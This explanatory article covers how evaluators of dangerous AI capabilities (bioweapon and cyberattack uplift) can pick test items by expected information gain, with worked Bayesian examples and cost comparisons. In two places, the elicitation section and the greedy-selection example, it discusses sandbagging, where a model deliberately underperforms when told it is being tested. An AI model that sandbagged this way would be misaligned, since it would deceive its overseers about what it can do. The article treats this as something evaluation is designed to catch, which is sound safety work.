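# Choosing test items for dangerous-capability evaluations by expected information gain

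## Dangerous-capability tests and the terms of Bayesian inference

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. The evaluator gives the model a set of items (an item is one question or task together with its scoring rule) and infers from the results how capable the model is. Good items are scarce because experts have to write them and stronger models can make them useless within months. The hardest items are also expensive to run. Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers a rule for choosing items when only a limited number can be used. The evaluator expresses current beliefs about the model as probabilities, calculates how much each available item should reduce the uncertainty on average, and gives the model the item with the largest average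 reduction, which is called the expected information gain.

### What the tests decide

Several large AI developers have published safety frameworks, documents that name capabilities they would regard as intolerable without safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice, developers test whether a new model has any of those capabilities and use the findings to inform decisions about safeguards and further development. Testing can start with little effort, by comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers look for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as competence at the laboratory bench. If no bottleneck remains, they may simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help.

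Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how such findings lead to a decision. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel ones. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1. It treated the model as if it did and applied the matching protections, including real-time classifiers and security controls against theft of the model's weights. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but still restricted access to dual-use research biology.

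These decisions require a defensible estimate but not certainty. Missing a capability leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while too much caution blocks legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

Passing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, rank tests by the severity of the danger they detect and use the most severe danger detected as their estimate, which is therefore a lower bound. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r and the model's true level is a distance d above the threshold, the chance that testing detects the crossing is 1 − exp(−rd). With r = 2 and d = 0.5,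 this is 63%, so testing misses more than a third of such crossings. Only tests between the threshold and the model's actual level raise this probability.

### Four formats and what one observation costs

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest format. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about laboratory troubleshooting, often with an image. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) classes it as multi-select, meaning more than one option may be right. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, one observation costs about nine cents if the question is 1,000 tokens long and the model writes 2,000 tokens to work out its answer. Writing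 the questions costs far more. In a February post, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated the cost of the VCT at $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research, at $2.9 million. Models seem to beat most such benchmarks within months.

A long agent task gives the model tools and a working environment and leaves it to act for hours. One example is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network built for attack exercises) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. The model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.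 Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, puts the best Opus 4.6 run at around ten hours. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a comparison of agents on AI research and development, reports similar inference costs, with means from $3.90 to $89.90 per task depending on the model.

A single run of this kind is a noisy observation. Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three out of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At $85 per run, ten runs of one item cost $850. Partial credit recovers some information from the failed runs. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5, a difference that pass/fail scoring would make harder to see.

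Capping the tokens saves money but changes what the item measures. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. In separate work on cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Hard agent tasks are also scarce. AISI based its estimates for the longest cyber tasks on only six tasks of eight hours or longer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but could not establish one without more hard tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, relying primarily on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

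Some questions have no answer key, so experts must grade the model's output. In Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so the score depends a good deal on the grader.

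Expert time accounts for most of the cost. In a related exercise, Anthropic and an outside partner paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. If two people work the full 16 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, one plan costs $3,200 before grading.

The most expensive format is the uplift trial, which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model and compares how they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, brought 153 novices into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million by METR's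 account, or about $12,400 per participant. It had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished. It also took eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it.

A laboratory trial can be worth paying for, even when multiple-choice answers cost cents, because the cheap formats can give different results. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the laboratory result with a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A novice would still have to carry out that protocol. An evaluator who only wants to know about written advice can use the cheap formats, but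 a thousand more multiple-choice items may barely reduce uncertainty about what a novice could do in the laboratory.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when asked, with refusal the most familiar example. Models with the same capabilities can easily differ in propensity. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so it may refuse a risky request that Mythos would help with. Developers therefore measure capability and propensity separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports cyber capabilities that match or exceed those of Mythos 5.1. In separate tests of its behavior as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

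A refusal on a capability test looks like a failure and can pull the score below what the model could achieve. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed, though even that version occasionally refused.

Much of the evidence on choosing safety test items efficiently comes from refusal benchmarks, which give a model harmful requests and score whether it declines. These benchmarks measure propensity rather than capability. A model may refuse a request it could not have fulfilled, or comply and give instructions that would not work. So even if a small set of requests is enough to estimate a refusal rate, an equally small set of tasks may not be enough to reveal a dangerous capability.

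Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and picking the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. An outcome therefore depends on the set-up as well as the item, and weak elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) can make a capable model look harmless.

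### Prior, likelihood, posterior and entropy

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has a certain laboratory skill, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. That 50% is the prior, the evaluator's belief before seeing any of the model's answers. The test should reveal the model's ability, which statisticians write as θ. Ability is usually a number on a scale, but here it has only two values, skill or no skill.

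The evaluator gives the model a question with four options, one of them correct. Suppose a model with the skill would answer correctly 90% of the time, because even a competent model makes mistakes, and a model without it would guess and be right 25% of the time. These figures give the likelihood, which is the assumed probability of each outcome for each value of θ. They come from a statistical model of how answers arise, often fitted to the answers of earlier AI systems, and they can be wrong.

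The tested model gets the question right. There were two ways for this to happen. It could have the skill and use it, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or lack the skill and guess well, with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Bayes' rule takes the share of the total that belongs to the first:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125) ≈ 0.78

The evaluator is now 78% sure. This is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next item. If the model had got the question wrong, the posterior would have been 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.375), or about 12%.

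Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains, in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the entropy is one bit, the same as for a fair coin, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The correct answer lowered it from 1 bit to 0.76. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.52, because lucky guesses are common on this item and slips are rare. The evaluator does not know beforehand which answer the model will give, so the expected information gain is the average of the two reductions, weighted by the probability of each answer.

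The same arithmetic applies to the novice trial. Hong and colleagues pooled their data in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The posterior probability that they help at all was 85.5%. For someone who began at even odds, this result reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.60, a gain of 0.4 bits from a trial that cost $1.9 million. That figure somewhat understates what the trial showed, because it counts only information about whether the models help at all. The trial also made effects above 2.6-fold look unlikely, which may matter more to a policymaker.

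An evaluator who treats all items alike pays for many that provide no information. If models with and without the skill pass an item equally often, the posterior equals the prior whether a model passes or fails. Anthropic's test of whether a model can design DNA that slips past the screening of gene-synthesis companies has five grading criteria, and every model achieved the maximum on two of them, so those two cannot help tell the models apart. Price also matters. One run of "The Last Ones" costs $85, which would also buy more than 900 multiple-choice answers, and the better purchase depends on what the evaluator is still uncertain about. Anthropic already reasons this way about uplift trials, which it may skip for models that do not push the frontier because the result is unlikely to change its assessment. That decision covers a whole format, but an item bank can hold hundreds of items that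 differ just as much in how informative they are.

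## How expected information gain ranks test items

An evaluator who wants to avoid running most of the items in a bank needs to rank them by a score that is available before the results are. In 1956 the statistician D. V. Lindley proposed expected information gain as such a score for experiments of any kind. He had in mind experiments meant to produce knowledge rather than decisions, which fits dangerous-capability tests a little awkwardly because developers run them to decide on safeguards. *Optimal experimental design*, a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), describes a solution that Bernardo published in 1979. If the experimenter's decision is which probabilities to report, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability reported for the truth, then Lindley's criterion picks the experiment with the highest expected reward. An evaluator whose job is to give honest probabilities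 to whoever decides on deployment therefore has a good reason to use it.

### Two ways to calculate the same gain

Let Y be the outcome of an item, for example pass or fail. The expected information gain, or EIG, is

EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | Y)]

H(θ) is the entropy of the prior, H(θ | Y) is the entropy of the posterior, and E averages over the possible outcomes. Here θ is the model's ability, but it could be anything else the evaluator wants to learn, such as whether the model crosses a threshold.

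A calculation about outcomes gives the same number:

EIG = H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)]

H(Y) measures how unpredictable the outcome is now. H(Y | θ), averaged over the prior on θ, measures how unpredictable it would still be if the evaluator knew the model's ability. This remaining unpredictability comes from noise, such as lucky guesses, slips and the randomness in how language models generate text. The gain is therefore the part of the outcome's unpredictability that comes from not knowing θ.

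The two calculations agree because of Bayes' rule, which can be written as an equality of ratios:

p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y)

The left side is the factor by which seeing the outcome y changes the probability of θ. The right side is the factor by which knowing θ changes the probability of y. Taking the logarithm of both sides and averaging over all pairs of θ and y turns the left side into H(θ) − E[H(θ | Y)], because the average of log p(θ | y) is minus the expected posterior entropy and the average of −log p(θ) is the prior entropy. The same steps turn the right side into H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)]. Both expressions equal the mutual information between θ and Y, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*.

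For pass/fail items the calculation from outcomes is usually the handier one. The response model already supplies the pass probabilities, so the evaluator never has to work out a posterior. (When an item has a great many possible outcomes, the averages get harder and evaluators estimate them by sampling.)

The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the outcome is independent of θ. It also cannot exceed H(Y), however expensive the item is. An $85 run of "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range, yields at most one bit if the evaluator records only whether the model finished. Recording the number of completed steps costs nothing extra and raises the limit to log₂ 33, or about five bits, because there are 33 possible outcomes. The real gain would be much lower, since a model that stops at step 17 is hard to tell from one that stops at step 18.

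### Three items and one skill

Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a model has some laboratory skill, so H(θ) is one bit. The bank holds three items. Item A is easy enough that models pass it 90% of the time without the skill and 95% of the time with it. Models pass item B 10% of the time without the skill and 80% of the time with it. They pass item C half the time with or without the skill, perhaps because the question is ambiguous and the answer key accepts only one of two sensible readings.

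For item B, the overall chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the outcome has an entropy of H(0.45) = 0.993 bits. The remaining entropy would be H(0.1) = 0.469 bits if the evaluator knew that the skill was absent and H(0.8) = 0.722 bits if the evaluator knew that it was present. These average 0.595 bits, so the expected gain is 0.993 − 0.595, or about 0.397 bits.

Calculating the gain from beliefs takes more steps but gives the same result. A pass raises the probability of the skill to 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889, which has an entropy of 0.503 bits. A fail lowers it to 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.182, which has an entropy of 0.684 bits. Weighted by the chances of a pass and a fail, the expected entropy is 0.45 × 0.503 + 0.55 × 0.684 = 0.603 bits, which is 0.397 bits below the original one bit.

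Item A has an expected gain of only 0.007 bits. A fail would cut the probability of the skill from 50% to 33%, but the chance of a fail is just 7.5%, and a pass raises the probability only to 51%. Item C has no expected gain, since both outcomes leave the probability at 50%.

| Item | Pass rate, skill absent | Pass rate, skill present | Entropy of the outcome | Expected entropy once θ is known | Gain (bits) | Gain after a pass on B (bits) |
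|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3843 | 0.3777 | 0.0066 | 0.0029 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.9928 | 0.5955 | 0.3973 | 0.1586 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the least predictable item can be the worst

The second term is needed because an item's outcome can be hard to predict without revealing anything about the skill. Skipping that term means giving the model whichever item has the least predictable outcome, which statisticians call uncertainty sampling or maximum-entropy sampling. In the example, this rule selects C, the only item that carries no information about the skill, because its outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. In a real item bank, the rule would favour questions with ambiguous wording, erratic graders or unreliable software environments, which are the items an evaluator would most want to remove.

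*Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) compares choosing questions by EIG with choosing them by the entropy of the answer, keeping everything else the same. Language models played Twenty Questions, asking yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. The EIG version did better in all 18 combinations of six models and three categories, by between 5 and 25 percentage points. The standard errors run up to five points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but an advantage in all 18 combinations is hard to explain by chance.

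The shortcut works when every item is equally noisy, or when there is no noise at all, because the second term is then the same for every item. Loxley and Cheung (2023), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements*, use the puzzle of finding one odd ball among many with a two-pan balance. The weighings have no noise, since anyone who knew which ball was odd, and whether it was heavy or light, could predict how the balance would tip. The best weighing is therefore the one whose possible outcomes are closest to equally likely. With AI models, some items are much noisier than others. Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten, so even someone who knew its ability perfectly would find the result of a single run close to a coin toss, whereas its answer to a factual question it knows well would hardly vary.

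Items can also differ in how relevant they are to what the evaluator cares about. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) discusses where to place temperature sensors in a building. Maximising the entropy of the readings tends to put sensors along the outer edge, where they are far apart and their readings are hard to predict from one another. But a sensor's readings are most informative about the area around it, and part of the area around an edge sensor lies outside the building.

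### Updating and choosing again

Suppose the evaluator runs item B and the model passes, so the probability that it has the skill is now 0.889. The gain from A falls to 0.003 bits, and the gain from C stays at zero. If the bank has a second item with the same pass rates as B, its gain is 0.159 bits, which is well under half of B's initial gain but still far more than the gain from A or C.

The order of the items can change as well. Suppose models pass an item D 20% of the time without the skill and 90% of the time with it. D is the mirror image of B, so the two have the same gain at even odds. After the pass on B, D is worth 0.178 bits and the copy of B only 0.159. The evaluator now thinks the skill is probably there, so another item is mainly useful for showing that this is wrong. D does this better because a model with the skill fails it only half as often as it fails B. A single ranking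 used for every model would not reflect this change.

Huan and colleagues stress that entropy falls on average but can rise after a single outcome. If the model fails the copy of B, which has a 28% chance of happening, the probability of the skill drops from 0.889 to 0.64 and the entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.94 bits. The evaluator is then less sure than before, but only because the earlier confidence was partly due to luck. The item is still worth running because the model passes in the other 72% of cases, and the entropy then falls to 0.11 bits.

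### Choosing one item at a time

Adaptive testing usually repeats this cycle. The evaluator calculates the expected gain of each remaining item, runs the item with the largest gain, updates their beliefs and starts again. The procedure is greedy because it chooses each item without considering the ones that will follow. Loxley and Cheung trace it to Lindley, along with the rule of stopping once the experimenter has collected a preset amount of information. The expected gains of the successive steps add up exactly to the expected gain of the whole test, but choosing the largest gain at each step does not necessarily give the largest total.

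Greedy selection, which picks the item with the highest expected gain at each step, can fail when items are informative only in combination. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model underperforms on purpose when told it is being tested. The evaluator can run the same task with and without a notice saying "this is a test", and wants to know whether the results differ. Suppose also that each run has an even chance of success, that the two results are independent under the prior, and that a model gives the same result every time it repeats a run. Either run alone has zero gain, because its result leaves the chance of success on the other at 50%. Both runs together show whether the results differ, which is a gain of one bit. A third item, a questionnaire, is passed 60% of the time by models whose results differ and 40% of the time by models whose results don't, so its gain is 0.029 bits. A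 greedy evaluator who can use only two items picks the questionnaire first, because each run alone has zero gain, and the total then stays below 0.06 bits whichever item comes second.

This case follows an example that Krause and Guestrin use to show that information gain does not always have diminishing returns. They also prove that if the outcomes are independent of one another once θ is known, each new item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. The sandbagging case does not meet that condition because, once we know that the results differ, a pass on one run implies a fail on the other. A test of a single ability comes closer to meeting it, because ability is supposed to be the only thing that links the answers.

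Under that condition, an evaluator who greedily picks a set of items in advance gets, even in the worst case, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain of the best possible set of the same size. Krause and Guestrin show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) notes that the proof does not carry over to adaptive testing. The reason is that returns diminish on average but not for every sequence of results. In the example above, a copy of B was worth 0.159 bits after the model passed B. If the model fails that copy, a third item of the same kind is worth 0.362 bits, because the evaluator is uncertain again. Some applications simply assume that returns diminish. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), for example, uses a language model to choose the questions and obtains the 63%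 bound by assuming that this model's entropies have diminishing returns.

The available guarantees for adaptive selection depend on the noise in the tests. For noise-free tests, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) cites a guarantee that the greedy rule needs, in expectation, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best possible policy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, that factor is 5.6. The paper also considers the problem of finding only which group the true hypothesis belongs to, which covers noisy tests. It constructs cases of this problem with n hypotheses in which greedy information gain needs on the order of n / log n times as many tests as the optimum. The greedy rule again does badly because some groups of tests are worth far more together than separately.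 *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) gives a more hopeful result. It shows that the greedy policy is near-optimal even with persistent noise, provided that different true outcomes remain distinguishable enough.

These bad cases are artificial, and greedy selection often does well in practice. Golovin and colleagues built an alternative rule that avoids the bad cases. It draws a link between every two hypotheses that the experimenter needs to tell apart and picks the test expected to cut the most links, weighted by probability. In their simulated experiments on how people choose between gambles, the new rule usually beat information gain, but in one setting information gain did slightly better.

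An evaluator can look further ahead by planning two items at once. For each possible first item and each outcome, the evaluator finds the best second item, then chooses the first item with the highest average total gain. With 300 pass/fail items, a greedy choice requires 300 gain calculations, planning two steps requires about 180,000, and planning three requires about 107 million. The extra computation is most likely to be worthwhile when an early choice determines which choices are possible later. In Loxley and Cheung's study of a searcher that moves through an area and can measure only near its current position, planning ahead cut the number of measurements by about half. Most banks of separate questions have no such constraint, since any item can follow any other.

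### When items have different prices

When test items differ widely in price, the standard approach is to rank them by expected bits per dollar rather than by expected information gain alone. Suppose item A is a multiple-choice question that costs $0.09 and item B is an agent run that costs $85. A yields 0.0066 / 0.09 = 0.073 bits per dollar, and B yields 0.397 / 85 = 0.005. A provides little information, but about 16 times as much per dollar as B. Sixty questions like A would cost $5.40 and provide almost as much information as B, allowing for slightly diminishing returns.

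This comparison assumes that the sixty answers are independent once θ is known and that both formats measure the same skill. If the formats measure different skills, as written advice and laboratory work do, the cheap item may provide no information about the ability that matters, and its gain per dollar would then be zero. The ratio is safest for comparing items of the same format. Comparing items across formats takes more work, most of it in building a response model that includes how well success on one kind of item predicts success on the other.

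Dividing by price can also fail when buying one item leaves too little money for a better one. With a budget of exactly $85 and a single copy of A, the rule buys A first, can no longer afford B, and finishes with 0.007 bits instead of 0.397. Krause and Guestrin describe a method that tries every possible group of three items as a starting point, fills the remaining budget by gain per unit cost, and keeps the best complete set. This restores the 63% guarantee for sets chosen in advance, but the number of calculations grows with the fifth power of the size of the bank instead of the square. For 300 items, that means trillions of calculations rather than tens of thousands. A simpler method guarantees half as much, about 32%, but its calculations grow only with the square. For a small bank, an evaluator could just check whether one expensive item provides more information than all the cheap ones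 together.

Evaluators can also rank items by expected information gain per unit of time rather than per unit of money. *Efficient sampling-based Bayesian Active Learning for synaptic characterization* takes this approach to experiments on living nerve cells, which may not stay healthy for long. Evaluators who have a few days between the end of training and deployment are in a similar position. A ten-hour agent run may be affordable but still a poor use of that time. However, evaluators can run many items in parallel, which is not possible with nerve cells.

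### Fisher information and D-optimality

Test designers have long used an older measure, Fisher information, which describes how precisely an item measures ability near one given value. It requires ability to be a continuous quantity. If P(θ) is the chance that a model of ability θ passes, the Fisher information of a pass/fail item is

F(θ) = P′(θ)² / [P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]

where P′ is the slope of P. The measure is high where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the pass rate. In a common response model, P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), with b for the item's difficulty and a for its discrimination, and the formula reduces to a²P(1 − P). That is quick to compute and needs no prior.

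F depends on θ, which is unknown. The usual solution is to plug in a best guess, which Huan and colleagues call "relatively crude". Rainforth and colleagues object that this relies on a point estimate of the quantity the test is supposed to discover. Early in a test, that estimate can be absurd. If the model passes its first item, its maximum-likelihood ability estimate is infinite, and every item in the bank has zero Fisher information at that estimate.

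A reasonable estimate can mislead too. Suppose the model's ability is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the evaluator plugs in the middle value, 0. A blunt item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.2. A sharp item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 4, so almost no model below 1 passes it and almost every model above 1 does. At an ability of 0, the blunt item has a Fisher information of 0.36 and the sharp item 0.28, so Fisher information ranks the blunt item higher. But the sharp item has the higher expected information gain, 0.63 bits against 0.32. Fisher information at 0 measures only how well an item separates abilities just above 0 from those just below it. The evaluator does not yet know that the ability is near 0, and the sharp item is very good at separating 2 from −2.

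Later in the test, the two measures rank the items the same way, because only an item's behavior near the estimate matters once the posterior is narrow. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the ability to either −0.1 or 0.1. The expected information gain is now 0.0026 bits for the blunt item and 0.0020 for the sharp one, so the blunt item ranks first, as it does under Fisher information.

There is also a setting in which they agree from the start. If the outcome is a linear function of ability plus normally distributed noise, and the prior is normal with variance σ², F is the same at every θ and the gain is

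EIG = ½ log₂(1 + σ²F)

A larger F always means a larger gain, so ranking items by either one gives the same order. Pass/fail items do not fit this model because their pass rates flatten out near 0 and 1.

If ability is a vector, with say one number for biological knowledge and another for planning, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the evaluator has to reduce it to a single score. D-optimality maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated abilities. Huan and colleagues show that in the linear model with normal noise, a Bayesian version that adds the prior's precision to the matrix ranks items exactly as EIG does. The classical version, which has no prior, can't rank candidates for the first item, because with two abilities the determinant after any single pass/fail item is zero.

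Fisher information can be added across items only when it is calculated at the same capability estimate, but an adaptive test updates that estimate after every answer. The Fisher information values used to choose the items therefore do not sum to the information in the finished test, whereas the expected information gains do.

Averaging Fisher information over the prior, instead of evaluating it at one point, is a compromise that takes little computation. In the five-ability example, the average is 0.91 for the sharp item and 0.22 for the blunt one. This picks the right item, but it makes the sharp item look four times as good when its expected gain is only twice as large. The exaggerated ratio could mislead an evaluator who divides by price.

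## Whether to learn an ability, an average score or a threshold crossing

Before ranking items by expected information gain, the evaluator has to decide what to learn: the model's ability, its average score on the whole bank, or only whether it has crossed the threshold at which the developer adds safeguards. If a skill is either present or absent, learning the ability and learning whether the model has crossed the threshold are the same task. If there is a third level of ability, the two tasks differ, and the best item for one purpose can be a poor item for another.

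### Two items that change places

Suppose a model's ability is low, middle or high with equal odds, and the danger threshold lies between middle and high. The bank holds two new items, D and E, with these pass rates and gains:

| Item | Pass rate, low | Pass rate, middle | Pass rate, high | Gain about ability (bits) | Gain about the threshold (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.479 | 0.125 |
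| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The information gain about ability is calculated in the usual way. The overall chance of a pass on D is 0.633, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.948 bits. Knowing the ability would still leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty, whatever its level, so the gain is 0.479 bits. For E, the outcome entropy is 0.837 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 0.636 bits, so the gain is 0.200 bits.

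To learn whether a model crosses the threshold, the evaluator merges low and middle into one group, "below", with a probability of two thirds. Models in this group pass D half the time on average, so the entropy of their outcome is 1 bit. Once the evaluator knows which side of the threshold the model is on, the expected entropy is therefore ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.469 = 0.823 bits, and D's gain falls to 0.948 − 0.823 = 0.125 bits. E's gain stays the same, because low and middle models pass it equally often.

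The other 0.354 bits that D provides are about whether a model below the threshold is low or middle, which doesn't affect the safeguards. After a model passes D, a second item like D would add 0.010 bits about the threshold, while E would add 0.215. E is then also the better item for learning ability, because the pass on D has almost ruled out the lowest level.

Educational testers face this problem in mastery tests, which decide only whether an examinee's ability reaches a cut point. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, treats such sequential classification as a different problem from sequential estimation. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2011) describes a common way to set up a mastery test. The tester sets an "indifference region" around the cut point, where either verdict would be acceptable.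 After each answer, the tester calculates the probability of all the answers so far for an examinee at the region's upper edge, and divides it by the probability for an examinee at the lower edge. The test stops when this ratio is large or small enough.

If the evaluator accepts a 5% error rate in each direction, the usual stopping points are ratios of 19 and 1/19. If the two abilities are middle and high, a pass on an item like E multiplies the ratio by 6 and a fail multiplies it by 4/9, so two straight passes or four straight fails end the test. Neither result on D changes the ratio, so a test made up of items like D would never end. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) approximates the length of such a test as log(1/α) divided by the average evidence per item, where α is the error rate. For items like E, that is about four items if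 the model's ability is high and five or six if it is middle.

These figures assume that there are enough items like E in the bank. Bartroff and colleagues warn that capping the number of items without changing the stopping points often makes the true error rates much higher than intended. This is a concern for dangerous-capability tests, which may have only a few items near the threshold.

### Predicting the score on the whole bank

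An evaluator may instead want the average score, perhaps to compare a new model with published results. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a criterion for this kind of goal, the expected predictive information gain. It measures how much the outcome of one item should reveal about the outcome of another item, drawn at random from the set the evaluator cares about:

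EPIG(x) = E[I(Y; Y*)]

Y is the outcome of the candidate item x, Y* is the outcome of the random target item, I is the mutual information between them, and E averages over target items.

Suppose the bank has 80 items like D and 20 like E. A low model would score 10% on this bank, a middle one 74% and a high one 84%, so most of the uncertainty about the score is about whether the model is low. D resolves that, and its predictive gain is therefore 0.23 bits, compared with 0.04 for E. An average score can be a poor guide to danger, because the harmless move from low to middle adds 64 points while crossing the threshold from middle to high adds only 10.

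The evaluator can correct for this by changing the target set. If that set contains only items like E, E has the higher predictive gain, 0.055 bits against 0.033.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which information about a model's parameters is useless for prediction. An experimenter measures an unknown smooth curve at points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², but only needs to know the curve between 0 and 1. As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information gained about the part between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

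The experiments comparing parameter gain with predictive gain concern a related task, choosing which examples to label when training a classifier. With a pool of 100,000 unlabelled examples, choosing by parameter gain produced a less accurate classifier than choosing at random, because it favoured obscure examples at the edges of the data. Predictive gain avoided this problem. On handwritten digits, its advantage over parameter gain was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. Experts choose the items in a capability test more carefully, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller there. But a bank that mixes textbook questions with tests of the few skills that really hold back an attacker resembles the digit pool, because it includes items with little bearing on what the test is meant to measure.

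*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) traces the practice of designing experiments around a chosen quantity to Bernardo's work in 1979. *When, Where, How* (2026) describes a recent version that needs no explicit ability parameter. It uses a pretrained model for tabular data and checks how much each possible label for a candidate would change the model's other predictions.

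### Aiming at the decision

Even the item with the largest expected information gain about the threshold may not be the most useful, because the two possible mistakes can do different amounts of harm. Suppose needless safeguards and a missed danger each carry a loss of 1. Before testing, the chance that the model is over the threshold is one third, so the developer would release it without safeguards. A pass on E raises that chance to 75%, so the developer would add safeguards. A pass on D raises it only to 47%, so D can't change the decision and has no value. Running E cuts the expected loss from 0.33 to 0.20.

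Now suppose a missed danger results in a loss of 6 units. The developer would start with safeguards and remove them only if the chance of danger fell below one in seven. A fail on D lowers the chance to 9%, which is enough, but a fail on E lowers it only to 18%. D now cuts the expected loss by 0.13 and E doesn't reduce it at all, although E still provides more information about the threshold.

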